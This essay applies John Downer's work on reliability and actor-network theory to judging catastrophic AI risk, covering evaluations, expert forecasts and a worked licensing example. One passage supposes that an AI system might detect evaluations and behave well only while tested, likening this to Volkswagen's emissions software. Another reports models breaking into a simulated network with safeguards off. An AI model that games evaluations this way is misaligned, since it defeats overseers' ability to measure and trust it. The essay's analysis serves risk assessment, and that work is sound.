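John Downer, who studies how experts assess dangerous technologies, asks in *Rational Accidents* (2024) how anyone can know that a machine almost never fails. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flying hours. A manufacturer would need about 3 billion test hours without such a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence. That would take 1,000 aircraft more than 340 years of flying day and night.

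Airliners are nevertheless extremely safe. Downer argues that our confidence in them rests mainly on their history. In his account, manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly similar aircraft for many millions of hours, and investigators learn from the crashes. In 1988, for example, part of the roof of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 tore off in flight, killing a flight attendant. Small cracks in the metal had joined up in a way that engineers had not expected, and the industry changed how it inspects ageing aircraft.

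Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because experts' reasonable beliefs turn out to be false. The official investigators put more of the blame on the airline's maintenance, so how far anyone could have foreseen the accident is debatable. If Downer is right, the weakness was a real example of a flaw like the imagined cracks in the bomber's wing, which nobody suspected and no researcher could have found in the designers' papers.

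Nuclear engineers cannot build up confidence in the same way. The world has only a few hundred power reactors, of many designs, and the public would not accept a meltdown every few years as a way of learning. They therefore rely more on calculation, although they have less experience to check it against. Downer concludes that nobody can know a reactor's reliability as precisely as official figures suggest. A nuclear engineer might answer that a reactor does not need to be as reliable if its containment works. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside.

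AI is like aviation in that heavy use reveals everyday errors quickly. Developers hear about a chatbot's common mistakes within days. But they also replace their models every few months, and each new model may be able to do things the last one could not. Downer's reason for trusting airliners therefore does not carry over to rare and severe AI failures. For those, AI looks more like nuclear power, though it may have no equivalent of the containment building.

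### AI evaluations as trials of strength

Developers and governments try to fill this gap with evaluations, in which they give an AI system a dangerous task under controlled conditions. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were active, and a setup mistake had given the models some extra access.

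This was a trial of strength in Latour's sense. The models have broken into networks, so a researcher need not believe in hidden potential to conclude that they can. Latour's approach also draws attention to the allies the models had during the test. The institute could restore the safeguards in one set of runs and add defenders in another. If the models succeeded in only two out of ten runs with defenders, the defenders would matter a great deal, and it would be worth finding out how many companies have them.

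A model's failure in such a test tells us less than a success. With clearer instructions, better tools or more time, it might have succeeded. A developer could also get a different result by repeating the test a year later with the same model and better software around it.

Testers also have to decide whether the test resembles what they fear. Downer earlier studied how engineers fire dead birds into running jet engines and argue about which birds to use, how many and at what speed. In 2009 a flock of Canada geese disabled both engines of an airliner leaving New York, and the pilots had to land on the Hudson River. The engines had passed the certification test, but the geese weighed more than the largest bird it covered.

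An AI system may also change its behaviour because it is being tested. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. An AI system that can recognise an evaluation might likewise behave well only until it ends, even if nobody designed it to. The scallop larvae at St Brieuc caused Callon's biologists many problems, but they did not behave differently because the biologists were watching.

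Nobody can release a deadly virus to see whether hospitals would cope, or put a country under AI control to see whether its citizens could regain control. Gradual disempowerment would be especially hard to test, because it might take decades and depend on how whole societies adapt. Testers can reproduce only parts of such catastrophes and must then argue about how the parts fit together.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) offer a way to organise that argument. They distinguish between human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence. For each outcome they ask what would have to go wrong at every stage, from the first failure to the failure of recovery. Evidence for one stage is not evidence for the rest. To argue that extinction would follow, for instance, someone has to explain why no group of people anywhere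 would survive and adapt.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability, but an invented example shows how their stages could produce one. Suppose the chance of a serious AI failure in a given year is 20 per cent, the chance that it then spreads widely is 50 per cent, the chance that people then fail to stop it is 20 per cent, and the chance that recovery then fails is 50 per cent. Multiplying these gives a 1 per cent yearly chance of permanent catastrophe.

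Now suppose the teams who would have to stop the failure rely on the same AI model that caused it. If that raises their chance of failing from 20 to 60 per cent, the yearly chance of catastrophe rises to 3 per cent. Neither testing the model alone nor interviewing the response teams about their training would reveal this shared dependence. A researcher who traced which systems the teams depend on would have a good chance of finding it. Tracing such dependencies is probably the most useful thing actor-network theory can add to an assessment of catastrophic risk.

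### Where the experts' numbers come from

Most of the other figures in that example would have to come from experts. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most specialists did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute found that a model had already done it by April 2025.

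These estimates depend on a trial of strength, so they are easier to examine than a bare opinion. An outsider can ask whether a model that does well on the test would help someone make a virus. The specialists also thought that safeguards on AI models, together with compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would bring the risk back down to 0.4 per cent. Even ten years without such an epidemic would do little to show whether they are right, because the chance of that is 97 per cent at the lower rate and 86 per cent at the higher one.

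Estimates of extinction differ much more. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median experienced forecaster gave 0.38 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. One group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5 per cent. Another group, asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent.

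The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. The wording of the question evidently affected the answers, perhaps because a specific story is easier to imagine. An actor-network researcher could study how such numbers come about, including who chose the wording, who received an invitation and who ignored it. Under the rule of symmetry, the researcher would explain the forecasters' 0.38 per cent the same way as the specialists' 3 per cent.

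Explaining how people arrived at a risk estimate does not establish whether it is right. A company's staff might give high estimates because a dangerous product also sounds like a powerful one, and those estimates could still be correct. If the staff would have given the same figures whether or not the danger was real, a regulator should ignore the figures rather than treat them as evidence that the danger is small.

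Experts' backgrounds may also affect their answers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals might all seek things such as resources or their own survival. The least concerned experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning about these ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about them.

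Checking forecasts against events is a better way to judge them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) examined questions from its 2022 tournament whose outcomes were now known. The specialists and the experienced forecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated progress in AI. But accuracy on these questions was unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk, so the results gave no reason to prefer the estimate of 3 per cent to that of 0.38 per cent.

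### An actor-network case against apocalyptic views

In *Por uma Inteligência Artificial actante*, published in 2026 in the Brazilian journal *Intellèctus*, Machado and Paulon use actor-network theory to question what they call apocalyptic views of AI. By "apocalyptic" they mainly mean work inspired by Marx and Michel Foucault that presents AI as a tool for controlling and exploiting people. They worry that this view leads to a paralysing pessimism, and argue that AI's risks result from the networks around the technology rather than being built into it.

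Machado and Paulon give the example of an algorithm that removes posts from a social network. The removal depends on the software, the poorly paid moderators who help set its standards, the servers and the company's policies. If the algorithm censors an activist, users may replace forbidden words with emojis, which changes the data the algorithm learns from. They conclude that people can turn AI to other purposes, for example by auditing algorithms or building open collections of data.

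This is a sensible answer to the view that nobody can resist AI, but it is little help in judging how large a risk is, since a danger that depends on a network can still be serious. The atomic bomb depended on thousands of people and things, and it still destroyed Hiroshima. Tracing the network may even raise the estimate of a risk, as it would if it showed that response teams rely on the model they have to stop.

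Machado and Paulon also borrow a 2021 description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns in text without understanding them. They use it to resist the idea that the technology is all-powerful. But by Latour's own standard, that description matters less than the UK institute's finding that the models got into the network, whether or not they understood it.

### An invented choice about licensing

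Suppose a government is considering whether to require a licence for training the most powerful AI models. Its advisers think licensing would cut the chance of a catastrophe over some period from 1 to 0.5 per cent, because inspectors would catch some dangerous systems. They also think it would raise the chance of entrenched control from 5 to 8 per cent, because a few licensed companies might become impossible to challenge.

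Let C be the harm from a catastrophe and E the harm from entrenched control, and assume that the two would not happen together. The expected harm is 0.01C + 0.05E without licensing and 0.005C + 0.08E with it. Licensing reduces expected harm only if 0.005C is greater than 0.03E, so a catastrophe would have to be more than six times as bad as entrenched control.

The threshold depends on how much the two risks change, not on their starting levels. A fall from 20 per cent to 19.5 would give the same answer as a fall from 1 per cent to 0.5. But the starting level matters if licensing removes a fixed share of the risk. If licensing halves a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe, the risk falls by only 0.1 percentage points, and a catastrophe would have to be more than 30 times as bad.

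A network study could improve some of these figures. Researchers could find out whether small companies could afford the licence, whether inspectors would depend on the licensed companies for computing power or future jobs, and whether a later government could cancel the scheme. If they found that small companies could share the cost of inspections, the advisers might expect the risk of entrenched control to rise only to 6 per cent. The threshold would then fall from six to two, which would change the government's decision if it considered a catastrophe four times as bad as entrenched control.

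The study could also test the claim that inspectors would catch dangerous systems. Researchers might follow an inspection and find that the company chooses which models the inspectors see. But they could not get the original 1 per cent from tracing connections alone. They would need evidence from evaluations, near misses and expert judgement, all of which leave a lot of uncertainty. They also could not discover how much worse a catastrophe is than entrenched control, because that is a moral question whose answer depends partly on how much future people count.

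Nobody can check directly whether network studies improve estimates of catastrophe, since that would require many catastrophes. Researchers could test them on events earlier in the chain that might lead to one. One group of forecasters might receive a network study of an AI company, and another group a statistical report of the same length. Both would then predict whether the company will have a serious security incident within a year, whether an outside evaluator will find a fault that its staff missed, and how long its next shutdown drill will take. Over enough companies, the better method should produce more accurate forecasts.

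A second test could use old cases, as long as the readers do not know how the cases ended. Researchers could choose 40 engineering projects, ten of which later failed badly, and write network studies of them with the names disguised, using only records made before anyone knew the outcome. Readers would then pick the ten projects they thought most likely to fail. Guessing would identify two or three of the real failures on average. If readers of the network studies found seven, and readers of ordinary summaries found four, that would show that network studies can reveal danger in advance. The shuttle programme could be one of the 40, with its records ending in 1985.
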